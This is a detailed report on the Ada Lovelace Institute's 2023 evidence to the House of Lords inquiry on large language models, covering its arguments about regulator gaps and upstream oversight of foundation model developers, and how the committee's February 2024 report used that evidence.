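# The Ada Lovelace Institute's evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on large language models, 2023

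## The inquiry, the institute and the documents on record

The Ada Lovelace Institute in London studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. In October 2023 it gave evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. The committee wanted to know how the country should respond to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The government planned to have existing regulators oversee AI, and the institute argued that this left the companies that build the underlying models largely unsupervised. The committee reported in February 2024.

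### Foundation models and the AI White Paper

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. LLMs are one kind of foundation model, an AI model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The inquiry's report, *Large language models and generative AI* (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, 2024), gives OpenAI's GPT, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's LLaMA as examples of LLMs.

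The same report briefly describes how developers build a large language model (LLM). They collect a very large body of text, often with automated programs that copy it from websites, and use it to adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers. They may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to improve its performance or to fit it for specialised work. The model bases its answers on probability and plausibility, which is partly why LLMs "hallucinate", or give answers that sound right but are false. It is not always possible to trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

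The developers of a foundation model are "upstream", and the firms and public bodies that build on it or use it are "downstream". The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records an example from Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, who appeared at the same hearing as the Ada Lovelace Institute. A financial services company may offer its customers a chatbot that relies on something like ChatGPT, which another company developed. The financial regulator can hold the financial services company to its rules, but in many such cases its powers don't extend to the company that developed the model.

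The government had set out its plans on 29 March 2023 in "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", usually called the AI White Paper. A white paper is a statement of policy and has no legal force. This one contained five principles for the use of AI: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields, using the powers they already had, and there would be no new AI regulator. The principles were non-statutory, so a regulator could ignore them without breaking the law. For a later stage, the government proposed a "duty to have regard", which would legally require regulators to take the principles into account but still allow them to decide against a principle after considering it.

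Katherine Holden of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, told the committee that the UK had more than 95 regulators, with varying expertise in AI. The White Paper promised "central functions", government teams that would support and co-ordinate the regulators and assess risks across sectors. In October 2023 these were only partly in place, and the Office for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was still setting up the team for assessing risk. Baroness Featherstone, a member of the committee, read out the White Paper's promise of guidance for regulators within six months and asked when the six months had begun. None of the witnesses could give her a date. Holden had heard from the Secretary of State that morning that more details would follow by the end of the year.

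### The inquiry

The House of Lords appoints the committee each session to consider the media, digital matters and the creative industries. The Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston chaired the committee, which had 13 members at the time, and Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, was its specialist adviser. The committee opened the inquiry on 7 July 2023 and looked one to three years ahead. It chose LLMs as "a comparatively contained case study" of the wider issues with generative AI, the kind of AI that creates text, images or other media.

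The call for evidence had six questions. Two were about the technology and its risks, and one was about how the UK compared with the EU, the US and China. The other three were about domestic regulation and closely matched the institute's interests. The committee asked how adequately the White Paper dealt with LLMs and whether they needed a tailored approach. It asked whether regulators had the expertise and resources to respond, particularly Ofcom (communications), the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection) and the Financial Conduct Authority. It also asked what the regulatory and non-regulatory options were, including the upstream question of at what stage of a system's life cycle an intervention would work best.

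Written submissions were due by 11:59pm on 5 September, according to the inquiry's official page, UK Parliament's *Large language models*. Hearings began a week later. Computer Weekly's *Lords begin inquiry into large language models* reports that Ian Hogarth, chair of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, told the first hearing that after 11 weeks he had ten people with real expertise in frontier AI, and that the private sector offered such people ten times the pay. Baroness Stowell also wrote to ten regulators on 14 September, including Ofcom and the exams regulator Ofqual, and all ten replied.

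By the end of November the committee had put 145 numbered questions to 41 expert witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence. Developers were well represented, with Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere, Stability AI and Aleph Alpha all sending someone.

A committee of this kind chooses its own subjects, calls for evidence, questions ministers and officials in public, and publishes conclusions and recommendations. It cannot make or amend law, give orders to a regulator or oblige the government to accept anything. The government must respond to its reports, and the European Audiovisual Observatory gave the time limit for this one as two months. The House may also debate a report, usually on a motion to "take note" of it, which commits nobody to anything. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records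 that peers debated this report on such a motion on 21 November 2024. Lord Griffiths of Burry Port remarked during the October hearing that the committee would need months for its report, that a debate and perhaps a law would follow, and that by then the argument would have moved on.

### The institute and its witness

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, established the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 with a commitment of £5 million over five years. The institute's *Our funders* lists eight organisations that collaborated in the founding: techUK, the Alan Turing Institute, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the funders Luminate and the Wellcome Trust, and three learned societies (the British Academy, the Royal Society and the Royal Statistical Society). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *About* gives its mission as "to ensure that data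 and AI work for people and society".

The institute describes itself as independent of government and the technology industry, most recently in its *Strategy 2025–28* (2025). Its funding mostly supports this description. The institute is legally and financially part of the Nuffield Foundation, which lists it among the "in-house programmes" in its accounts and is itself funded by an endowment worth £596 million at the end of 2025. The foundation's *Annual report 2025* (2026) puts the institute's spending at £3.23 million for 2024 and £2.87 million for 2025, with an average staff of about 27. Outside grants fell from £1.86 million in 2024, more than half of that year's spending, to £376,000 in 2025. The institute's named outside funders include Luminate, the Health Foundation and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public body, so "independent of government" is best read as a claim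 about who decides on the research. The institute names no AI developer among its funders.

Michael Birtwistle, its associate director for law and policy, spoke for the institute on 17 October 2023. He had earlier worked at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, and said he was not speaking for it. The other two witnesses were Ostmann and Holden, whose organisations had both helped found the institute in 2018. Policy circles in this field are small, and the committee had links to the same organisations. Wooldridge, its adviser, also held a post at the Alan Turing Institute and had agreed to safeguards against conflicts of interest. Lord Kamall, who opened the questioning, declared that he had once sat on a techUK advisory panel. The witnesses still disagreed on the main point. TechUK and the Alan Turing Institute broadly welcomed the White Paper, while Birtwistle told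 the committee that the conditions for its success were not in place.

### The written submission

It is hard to establish from the committee's report whether the institute also submitted written evidence. The list of witnesses in Appendix 2 uses one asterisk for those who gave only oral evidence and two for those who gave both oral and written evidence. Each written submission also has a reference number beginning with "LLM". The institute is marked with two asterisks, but no reference number is listed for it.

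Of the 19 organisations with two asterisks in the alphabetical list, only the institute has no number beside its name. The numbers run from LLM0001 to LLM0120, with LLM0012 missing. Nothing connects that number to the institute, and the gap could have another cause, such as a submission that its author withdrew or that the committee kept confidential.

Numbered submissions are usually easy to find. For example, *Oxford Internet Institute, University of Oxford—written evidence (LLM0074)*, by Bean, Kirk and colleagues, is on Parliament's website under that number, and the Alan Turing Institute (2023) put its response on its own site. Web searches found nothing comparable from the Ada Lovelace Institute, and UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the inquiry's list of publications, includes no letter or report from it. Appendix 2, the publications list and web searches therefore provide no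 evidence that the institute made a written submission to this inquiry, though Parliament's full index of written evidence could still include one.

A clerical error would explain the asterisks, and the appendix contains other such errors. Stability AI has two asterisks in the alphabetical list, but its witness has only one in the list of hearings. Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright scholar at Brunel University, has two asterisks in the list of hearings but one in the alphabetical list, next to two numbers for written evidence. But the institute's marking is the same in both lists, so an error would have had to occur twice or be copied from one list to the other.

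The committee may instead have received a document that it counted and never published. The one known candidate is the institute's report on the US Food and Drug Administration as a model for regulating AI. Birtwistle told the members that the institute would release it soon and that he hoped to share an advance copy. But the committee seems to have numbered even the letters it received from regulators, since LLM0098 to LLM0107 belong to exactly the ten regulators that Baroness Stowell had written to. It would probably also have numbered a report from the institute that it treated as evidence.

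One more clue from the hearing is ambiguous. Lord Kamall told Birtwistle that "evidence from the Ada Lovelace Institute" described the government as setting itself "a harder regulatory challenge than other international legislators", and asked which legislators it had in mind. Birtwistle supposed that the comparison was with the EU, the subject of most of the institute's analysis outside the UK. He did not name a document or question the word "evidence".

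Kamall could have been quoting either a submission or *Regulating AI in the UK*, the institute's report criticising the White Paper's proposals, which came out in July 2023, the same month as the call for evidence. PoliticsHome's *Government Warned Against Allowing Big Tech Firms To "Dictate" AI Policy* called the report "damning", and Birtwistle referred at the hearing to research from earlier in the summer. A few minutes earlier, Kamall had also summarised techUK's view of the White Paper, although techUK, according to Appendix 2, gave the inquiry no written evidence. He was evidently drawing on more than the numbered submissions, which makes the July report the likelier source, but the wording has not been traced to it and the attribution remains open.

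The July report and several other items the institute made public that year are easy to mistake for evidence to the Lords. In March it published its *Briefing on AI White Paper* (2023). On 13 June its interim director, Fran Bennett, spoke about the White Paper in a House of Commons committee room to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers with no official standing in either House. The Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) covers the event. Shortly before the October hearing the institute also released a review of how the UK public sector was using foundation models. All of these bear on the institute's views, but the transcript of 17 October records what it told the committee, in the answers to questions 37 to 45.

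## What the institute argued about foundation models and regulators

Birtwistle's answers to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee were short, and he sometimes referred members to the institute's research. The institute gave the detail in three publications from 2023: the July report on the White Paper, the October review of foundation models in the public sector, and the December report on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

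### The conditions for regulating AI at its point of use

At Q 38, Lord Kamall asked whether sector regulators would deal with LLMs better than a single statutory AI regulator. Birtwistle saw many advantages in regulating AI as close as possible to the point of use, because its effects depend so much on context, and he did not argue for a single regulator. Ostmann had just given the example that using an LLM to write poetry carries different risks from using one to recommend medical treatment.

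Birtwistle objected that this approach works only if the regulators together cover every area where AI is likely to matter, have enough money and legal power, and have someone to co-ordinate them. He told the committee that the institute's research strongly indicated that the UK did not meet these conditions.

He was referring to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), which Matt Davies wrote with contributions from Birtwistle and a colleague. It makes 18 recommendations and judges the White Paper by three tests: coverage (whether the principles would reach the whole economy), capability (whether regulators and others have the powers and resources to apply them) and urgency (whether this would happen soon enough). The institute expected the first version of the government's framework in mid-2024. By then, it expected, new models would already be part of everyday products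 and bad practices would be harder to correct.

Birtwistle argued for urgency at Q 44. He said that within a year LLMs had gone from impressive demonstrations to being part of search engines and office software, and that even a Bill published the next day would probably take months or years to come into force. Holden drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same pace of change. She thought the White Paper's flexible approach could adapt as the technology changed, whereas the EU had had to scramble to rework its AI Act when generative AI arrived. Her point is a fair warning against detailed rules for particular technologies, but it is a weaker objection to the institute's proposals, which would mostly have given regulators powers, money and information they could use whatever the technology.

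The other two witnesses supported the White Paper but also accepted some of Birtwistle's argument. Ostmann agreed that the approach was "demanding in its conditions for success", and Holden said it would work only if regulators had the capacity for their new role, which would require additional funding. The witnesses disagreed mainly about powers.

### Sectors without a regulator

At Q 42, Birtwistle described the gaps in coverage. The UK has no regulator for recruitment or employment, so nobody would apply the White Paper's principles to some high-risk uses of AI there. The White Paper also did not make clear who would apply them in the public sector. Some public services have a regulator, but central government's administration of benefits and tax does not. In its July report, the institute also identified gaps in policing and education, where regulation is uneven, and in unregulated parts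 of the private sector such as retail.

For that report the institute commissioned the law firm AWO to work through three hypothetical cases of harm. AWO assumed that the government would carry out the White Paper's proposals and that Parliament would pass the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which would have loosened data protection law. The table gives some of AWO's ratings.

| Hypothetical case | Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Could the person discover and prove it? | Is redress practical? |
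|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system manages shifts in a workplace | Unlikely | Low to medium | No: it takes a civil claim or an employment tribunal |
| An AI system analyses biometric data for a mortgage application | Medium | Poor | Yes: the Financial Ombudsman Service is free |
| A benefits chatbot, built on a foundation model, gives wrong advice | Very unlikely | Poor | Yes: a departmental scheme, with an appeal to the Parliamentary Ombudsman |

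The ratings support the argument about coverage, since the mortgage case is the only one with a strong sector regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, and the only one where prevention has a reasonable chance. The ratings for redress are better, as AWO considered it impractical only for the worker. Three cases that the institute chose itself can't show how common such gaps are.

General laws, notably data protection law and the Equality Act, apply in all three cases. AWO doubted that the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could enforce these laws reliably, because they lacked powers, resources and information. It added that the two regulators had not always used the powers they had, which suggests that new powers alone would not be enough.

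The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023) covers government in more detail. The institute reviewed the literature, held two roundtables with experts and commissioned the AI Law Consultancy to survey UK law in June and July 2023. The consultancy found no UK law that explicitly mentioned foundation models or LLMs. A regulator that takes action on these models without a clear legal power therefore risks being challenged in court for exceeding its powers.

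Birtwistle cited this review at Q 38 as evidence of "significant use" of foundation models in public services, but the review supports a weaker claim. Leaders in local authorities reported that many staff were using tools such as ChatGPT informally. Beyond that, participants knew only of demonstrations and prototypes, and of no live system open to large numbers of civil servants or the public.

The other two witnesses did not dispute the gaps. In its written response to the inquiry, the Alan Turing Institute warned that LLM risks could fall between regulators, or under several that issued contradictory guidance. Ostmann and Holden both looked to the central functions to prevent this. Birtwistle agreed at Q 41 that central co-ordination mattered, but said that regulators can do nothing about a gap outside their legal scope. His example was the self-driving car. Driver licensing is designed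 for humans, and no regulator can make it fit a car without a human driver, so the government has to change the policy. He therefore wanted a formal process for reporting such gaps to government policymakers.

### The upstream gap

Birtwistle told the committee at Q 43 that "the big gap" in the government's approach was the ability to look upstream. Many of a foundation model's risks come from its developer's decisions, while the White Paper was mainly about how people use AI. He thought very few regulators had the scope and powers to look at developers.

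He illustrated the problem with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices. The MHRA uses safety-case regulation, which means a developer must show that a product is safe before it may be sold or used, so the regulator can examine the whole supply chain behind the product. If a company builds a medical device on a foundation model, the MHRA can tell the model's developer that the model must not discriminate when it is part of a medical device. But it cannot secure that change for the model's other users. A recruitment firm that built on the same model might still get the discriminatory version, and there is no recruitment regulator to object.

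At Q 40 he had listed the features of foundation models that make this worse. They are general, so a single fault can spread to many sectors, and their capabilities sometimes jump unpredictably. Very large numbers of people can use them. Other companies can also fine-tune or retrain them, which makes it harder for the original developer to foresee downstream risks. These later changes also limit what upstream regulation could achieve, because a check on the developer cannot catch a fault that someone else introduces afterwards. The institute wanted upstream powers in addition to regulation at the point of use.

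Ostmann described much the same gap from the position of companies that use the models. The financial services company in his chatbot example remains responsible for the chatbot, but may be unable to check it properly if the model's developer won't explain how it built the system or what data it used. The Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office can act against developers, but only on issues within their remits, and other risks at the development stage may have no regulator.

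His remedy was milder than the institute's. He wanted "at the very least" transparency or reporting requirements for developers, and a shared framework so that dozens of regulators would not each have to approach the same companies. He also wanted legislation to make it easier for regulators to share what they find. The Alan Turing Institute had gone further in writing. As one option, it suggested an approach close to safety-case regulation, in which developers would have to prove that their systems meet specified properties and an outside expert body would verify the proof.

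TechUK disagreed more clearly. Holden said that many regulators already had sufficient powers to oversee LLMs, even if they lacked capacity. She cited the Information Commissioner's Office, which had recently issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over Snapchat's AI chatbot. She argued that before giving regulators new powers, the government should review in depth which risks were new and how far existing regulation dealt with them. The Frontier AI Taskforce could do much of this work.

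Birtwistle answered that her description fitted perhaps five or six regulators, mostly digital ones, and that dozens of others had no such powers. Even Ofcom was in effect at least half a dozen regulators in one body, with different powers in each field. A month later, on 21 November, the committee heard from some regulators directly. Akin Gump's *Digital Lords Committee Hears Evidence from Artificial Intelligence (AI) Firms and Regulators* (2023), a law firm's note on the hearing, describes them as "broadly confident" about dealing with LLMs. That supports Holden on those regulators, but is little evidence about the others among the more than 95 regulators.

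The Snap case doesn't settle the matter either, since it was about data protection at a company that offered a chatbot to the public. Her call for a review is harder to dismiss, because the institute had itself recommended in July that the government review the obstacles to enforcing existing law on foundation models. But techUK wanted the review before any decision on powers, while the institute wanted the government to set aside parliamentary time for legislation immediately.

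### Money, duties and a voice for those affected

Birtwistle said at Q 41 that people trust planes not to fall out of the sky because the country properly equips and empowers the Civil Aviation Authority, and that the same is true of medicines, food and rail. Such regulators have budgets of tens of millions of pounds a year, which he thought was the right guide to funding AI regulation, whether by one body or many. When Baroness Featherstone asked the witnesses for a figure, Holden replied that Birtwistle's seemed roughly right.

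Nobody had costed it, however, and he did not say whether the figure was for each regulator or for all of them together. The figure may also be low, given that a footnote in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), the December report on the FDA, puts the Civil Aviation Authority's revenue at £140 million and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's at around £90 million. The Alan Turing Institute also asked for new funding and noted that the White Paper had allocated none.

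The institute also thought that the duty to have regard was too weak. Birtwistle called it "very minimalistic" at Q 43 and said that some regulators privately doubted it would affect their decisions. The committee could not check those private remarks, but the July report also argued that a regulator could fulfil the duty merely by telling the government that it had considered the principles. The institute wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament against set indicators and to publish data that would let others judge whether the framework was reducing harm. The Alan Turing Institute also wanted to put the principles into law, mainly because it feared that regulators would otherwise interpret them inconsistently and that companies would look for the easiest route.

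All three witnesses favoured audit and assurance, meaning checks on whether an AI system does what its developer or user says it does. The institute made its most specific proposal in the October review, where it suggested independent audits of every foundation model system before government uses it. Companies would have a financial reason to comply, because they could not win government contracts otherwise. The institute welcomed a scheme by researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, under which auditors examine the company's internal controls, then the model, and then each product built on it.

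The institute acknowledged that no accepted standards for AI audits existed and that an audit cannot make political choices. An audit might show, for example, that a new system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accuses fewer people than the old one but accuses a different section of the population. Deciding whether that is acceptable would still require a political judgement.

This is partly why the institute wanted civil society and affected people to have a say. At Q 41 Birtwistle said that the organisations representing them were often the first to understand how AI was affecting people, and that what they learned should inform the government's central assessment of risk. The July report recommends formal, funded channels for them. It also proposes a pilot for an "AI ombudsman", a single point of contact that would take up complaints and show regulators where harm was occurring. The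 institute warned that some civil society organisations depend on money from large companies and may not be independent. Ostmann supported open and inclusive processes in general terms, and Holden said she agreed with everything Birtwistle had said on the subject.

### From voluntary commitments to approval before sale

The hearing took place two weeks before the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Birtwistle expected much discussion of voluntary commitments by developers. He thought these were necessary for the time being because legislation would be slow, and he urged governments to secure detailed ones. But he said the commitments on transparency, information sharing and model evaluation should eventually form the basis of a legal accountability framework (Q 43).

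The July report describes how this could work. Developers would notify the government when they began large training runs, give access to training data, and share their internal audit results and supply chain information. These requirements could start as voluntary agreements or contracts and later become law. The Alan Turing Institute took a similar view. It considered voluntary protocols insufficient on their own, but quicker to set up than regulation and a possible basis for it.

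Birtwistle told members there was a lot to learn from the FDA's requirements for products before they reach the market. The report he promised them, *Safe before sale*, came out in December, after the hearings had ended. The institute interviewed 20 experts for it and compared foundation models with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk category. The developer of such a device agrees a testing protocol with the FDA and must then prove the device safe and effective at several "approval gates" before testing it on people or selling it. The FDA can inspect the developer's data and processes at will.

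The institute recommended a similar approval gate for foundation models, including independent audits, and a further gate for applications in high-risk areas. It acknowledged that the cost of compliance could favour large companies and that regulators might come to depend on the industry's expertise. It also acknowledged that the FDA mostly judges devices for narrow uses, whereas a foundation model is not built for a particular use.

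This last difficulty is the most serious, because testing whether something is safe and effective requires knowing what it is for. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, concluded that FDA-style checks suit finished applications best. For foundation models it saw "potentially intractable challenges", such as identifying all the possible harms in advance, and suggested that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk might work better. It wanted developers to be required, at a minimum, to document their models and training data. Ostmann had asked the committee for much the same thing, and so had the Ada Lovelace Institute in July. The case for making developers disclose information was therefore much stronger than the case for an approval gate, which the Ada Lovelace Institute said would take significant work to define.

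### Whether to create a new body

Birtwistle told the committee that the institute had taken no position on whether the missing functions should go to a new body, to the central functions or to existing regulators. He was answering Baroness Harding of Winscombe, who had asked at Q 42 about bodies that work across every sector without regulating each in detail, such as the National Cyber Security Centre. He found that an interesting model.

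The institute's publications were slightly less neutral. In July it suggested that the government could consider a "backstop regulator" for sectors that no regulator fully covers, or widen the remits of existing regulators instead. In December, in a report for regulators in any country, it wrote that there "might be a need for an upstream regulator" of foundation models.

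## How the committee's February 2024 report used the evidence

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024 as HL Paper 54. The institute had taken no position on whether AI oversight needed a new body, and the committee did not ask for one. The committee supported "the overall White Paper approach" and complained mainly that the government was too slow to give existing regulators the means to carry it out.

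Regulation takes up a fairly small part of the report. Of the 61 numbered conclusions and recommendations, 13 come from the chapter on the White Paper. Most of the others concern subjects that Birtwistle barely discussed, such as competition, computing power, security risks and copyright. The committee's broadest criticism was that the government had moved "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety" and was neglecting the opportunities and the more immediate risks.

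### The references to the institute

The committee cited the institute in four paragraphs and five footnotes.

| Paragraph | Subject | What the committee cited |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | What LLMs could do for public services | The October 2023 review of foundation models in the public sector (notes 156 and 157) |
| 188 | Concerns about relying on some 90 regulators | A blog post of June 2023, "Regulating AI in the UK: three tests for the Government's plans" (note 310) |
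| 190 | The central functions | The answers to Q 41 (note 312) |
| 207 | Developers' responsibility for their models | Birtwistle's answer to Q 38 (note 332) |

Apart from these, the institute appears only in the list of witnesses. The summary of conclusions doesn't mention it or credit any other witness.

None of the five footnotes refers to written evidence from the Ada Lovelace Institute, whereas the committee cited the Alan Turing Institute's numbered submission in 16 footnotes. Like the missing reference number, this suggests that the Ada Lovelace Institute submitted no written evidence, since a committee that relied so heavily on written submissions would probably have cited one from the institute.

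The committee also did not cite the institute's two most detailed publications on regulation, *Regulating AI in the UK* and *Safe before sale*. *Regulating AI in the UK* was the full report that followed the June blog post in July, but the committee cited only the blog post. *Safe before sale* came out in December, before the committee's report went to print on 29 January.

The committee considered medicine as a model for regulating LLMs and praised its "robust system of phased discovery trials". But Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, had said that no existing AI tests would match even the first stage of such trials. This is a practical objection to the institute's proposed approval gate, because a regulator can't make approval depend on a test that nobody has developed.

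### The paraphrases and the transcript

The committee used the public-sector review carefully. It wrote that LLMs offered significant opportunities for public services if problems of ethics, reliability, security and interpretability could be overcome. It added that public bodies were "already starting to trial" such services, which is closer to what the review had found than Birtwistle's phrase "significant use". The committee then recommended that the government explore acquiring its own LLM, probably by commissioning one from an outside developer. Birtwistle had not raised this idea at the hearing.

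In paragraph 188, the committee named the institute as one of three examples of the "many stakeholders" who worried about gaps, overlapping remits and inconsistent enforcement. The others were the legal charity Public Law Project and the law firm Taylor Wessing. The committee did not say which of the three had raised which concern.

Paragraph 190 attributes the evidence less exactly. The committee wrote that the institute and techUK had both "emphasised that the central function teams were key to the White Paper's success" and thought it critical to resource them well. In the committee's transcript, Holden made both points, in almost the same words. Birtwistle, who spoke after her and Ostmann, agreed with "almost everything" they had said and endorsed their comments on resources.

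The attribution is therefore fair in showing that Birtwistle agreed, but misleading about what he emphasised. His own contributions to that answer were a formal route for reporting gaps to policymakers, a role for civil society, and a comparison with the budgets of safety regulators. The committee attributed none of these to him.

The report also made no recommendation on whether the central functions should be independent of ministers, although all three witnesses agreed that they should be. Holden wanted them to be independent and to report almost directly to Parliament, though she accepted that this would take more money and parliamentary time. Birtwistle could not "see many disadvantages" to it, and Ostmann said that regulators had strongly favoured independence when his institute interviewed them. Baroness Featherstone replied that she thought the committee had "got that message".

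The paraphrase in paragraph 207 matters more. The committee correctly reported Birtwistle's view that the White Paper focused on the use of AI and not its development. It then said he thought regulators had "limited capacity" to deal with problems that began with upstream developers, whereas he had said that very few regulators had "the scope and powers" to look at developers.

At the hearing, Holden had separated capacity from legal powers, saying she thought many regulators had enough power over LLMs and might lack only capacity. Because "capacity" can also include legal powers, the paraphrase blurs the main disagreement between her and Birtwistle. More money would let a regulator hire the staff it lacks, but giving it authority over a developer requires a change in the law.

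The committee also placed Birtwistle's remark in a section on liability, which is largely about who is legally responsible when something goes wrong. But he was talking about whether a regulator could examine a developer's decisions at all, ideally before anyone was harmed.

### Regulators, powers and safety tests

The committee recommended new powers despite the blurred wording. Its main evidence was its correspondence with ten regulators, which showed that they were unevenly prepared. Ofcom had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts, and the Financial Conduct Authority had more than 75 data scientists. The Equality and Human Rights Commission had no data scientists or specialists in AI governance. It wanted to build up its own data science but had little money to do so.

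Birtwistle gave the MHRA as an example of a regulator with the power to look all the way up the supply chain, but it had only one and a half posts in AI governance and two data scientists.

The committee found that several regulators also lacked the power to gather information from developers or examine AI systems in use. It recommended giving "the main regulators" standard powers to obtain information and carry out technical, empirical and governance audits, backed by sanctions strong enough to deter serious wrongdoing.

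This is close to what the institute wanted, but it may cover fewer regulators. Birtwistle was concerned about the dozens of smaller regulators, and the committee did not say which regulators it counted as the main ones.

The committee offered less for areas without a regulator. The Royal Academy of Engineering had pointed out that no regulator was directly responsible for cross-sector issues such as accuracy, interpretability and bias. The committee recommended that the central functions and regulators publish guidance on such issues. This could help regulators act consistently, but recruitment and the administration of benefits would still have no regulator to enforce the guidance. The committee also took no position on the duty to have regard, which it mentioned only in a footnote, or on Birtwistle's suggestion that regulators report to Parliament.

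The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee shared the institute's concern about the central functions and based its conclusion on newer evidence. It questioned four regulators on 21 November 2023, nearly eight months after the White Paper. Yih-Choung Teh of Ofcom was still unclear what "shape" the promised support would take, and Stephen Almond of the Information Commissioner's Office suggested that regulators were "keen to see progress". The government said that its co-ordination and support teams had 23 staff, ten of whom worked on evaluating risk. The committee called the pace "inadequate" and blamed the government's priorities. It recommended that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology prioritise resourcing the teams and publish an update on staffing.

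The committee was blunter about voluntary commitments than Birtwistle, who had called them necessary for the time being and a basis for later law. The committee thought it "naïve" to believe they would be enough in the long term, and gave several reasons. The recent turmoil over OpenAI's governance had shown that the leaders who make such promises can change overnight. The government had no safety-testing agreements with Chinese companies. There was also no clear power to make a developer follow safety advice before releasing a model, or to have a dangerous model withdrawn afterwards.

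The committee therefore recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. Developers would have to share the results with the government, which could require compliance with safety recommendations, suspend a release or order a recall. Like the institute's approval gate, this would let the government stop a model before it reached the public. However, safety-case regulation puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the committee tied the powers to suspend or recall a model to "a credible threat to public safety". A model that discriminated against job applicants might never qualify as such a threat.

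The committee acknowledged that choosing which models to test would be difficult. Size, computing power and cost are imperfect signs of risk, and capability, probably the most useful measure, is the hardest to assess. The committee wanted the government's AI Safety Institute to develop a combination of measures and to avoid creating barriers for smaller or more open developers.

### Legislation and liability

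The institute and the committee differed most clearly over legislation. In July 2023 the institute had urged the government to set aside parliamentary time immediately. The committee concluded that "extensive primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs" was not yet appropriate, because it considered the technology too new, the uncertainties too high and the risk of accidentally stifling innovation too great.

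The committee's witnesses were divided over legislation. Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School wanted an early start and said that developers should not have a "free pass". The Glenlead Centre warned that without legislation the UK would become a "rule-taker", because companies would follow the stricter rules of other countries. But the software firm Mind Foundry feared that badly designed rules would hamper opportunities. Bean and colleagues of the Oxford Internet Institute saw some uses for legislation but, in the committee's summary, thought that standards and gaps in regulation needed clarifying first.

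Rachel Coldicutt of the consultancy Careful Industries gave the fullest description of the difficulty of deciding when to regulate. Acting quickly may produce poor rules that discourage useful work, but if Parliament waits, it may spend years untangling established business models. She preferred stronger strategic direction from the government, along with measures to prevent harm.

Birtwistle had made the second half of this argument at Q 44, when he said that regulating a technology was much harder once people used it on a mass scale. The committee accepted that delay had drawbacks, but treated this as a reason to produce guidance and standards quickly.

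The disagreement between the committee and the institute is narrower than it appears. The committee rejected a large Act on LLMs alone and left wider AI legislation outside its inquiry. The institute's main proposals were not specific to LLMs, so the objection that the technology is too new applies only weakly to them. The committee's own plans for information powers and recalls would almost certainly need legislation too, because the government needs legal authority to force a company to withdraw a product. The committee did not explain what form this legislation should take.

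The committee found no agreement on liability. Microsoft argued that developers could not manage the risks of the many downstream uses they never see. Zoë Webster of the telecoms company BT worried instead that BT would be held responsible for a foundation model without knowing its training data, its limits or how the developer had tested it. The regulators also differed. The Information Commissioner's Office thought it could act along the whole supply chain, while Ofcom focused more on downstream services.

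The committee decided that developers "bear some responsibility" but could not say how much. It asked the government to have the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law in England and Wales, examine liability along the whole chain, including for openly available models. The review would settle who is legally responsible, but it would not by itself allow any regulator to inspect a developer, which was the gap Birtwistle had described.

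The committee took its account of the "many hands" problem, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many companies are involved, from the Alan Turing Institute. *Model behaviour* (2024), a legal commentary on this part of the report from Technology's Legal Edge, used the Ada Lovelace Institute's work to explain the same problem. The commentary's use of that work is not evidence that it shaped the committee's view.

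### The institute's influence on the conclusions

The committee's recommendation for a Law Commission review can be traced to John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York. He suggested that the commission look at liability for models that other companies have customised. The committee reported his suggestion and, three paragraphs later, recommended a wider review. No recommendation can be traced to Birtwistle's evidence in this way.

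The timing also counts against a large role for the institute. Baroness Stowell wrote to the ten regulators a month before Birtwistle appeared, so the committee was already investigating whether they were ready. In their written evidence, which was due even earlier, Bean and colleagues complained that the government had given little detail about the central functions, and cited an Alan Turing Institute report that found regulators ill-equipped to manage AI risks. They also suggested paying for the work with an AI fee modelled on the data protection fee that partly funds the Information Commissioner's Office.

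Other witnesses also made the points on which the committee and the institute agreed. At the October hearing, Ostmann described how regulators differ in their powers to make rules, gather information and enforce the law. The committee's findings on powers follow his account at least as closely as Birtwistle's. On mandatory testing, the committee cited the Law Society and the AI entrepreneur Baoli Zhao, and noted that large technology companies had led many of the calls for further action.

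The committee did not recommend the institute's more distinctive proposals: a formal route for reporting gaps to policymakers, a stronger duty on regulators, budgets on the scale of other safety regulators' and an approval process modelled on the FDA's. Birtwistle may still have made members more confident of conclusions they were already reaching, but their private discussions are not on record.

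One recommendation may draw partly on his evidence. At Q 41 he had asked for civil society to contribute to the government's central assessment of AI risk, and the committee recommended that the government consult civil society on the societal risks in its AI risk register. The committee gave no source for the idea, and Holden had also wanted civil society involved in reviewing the risks of LLMs.

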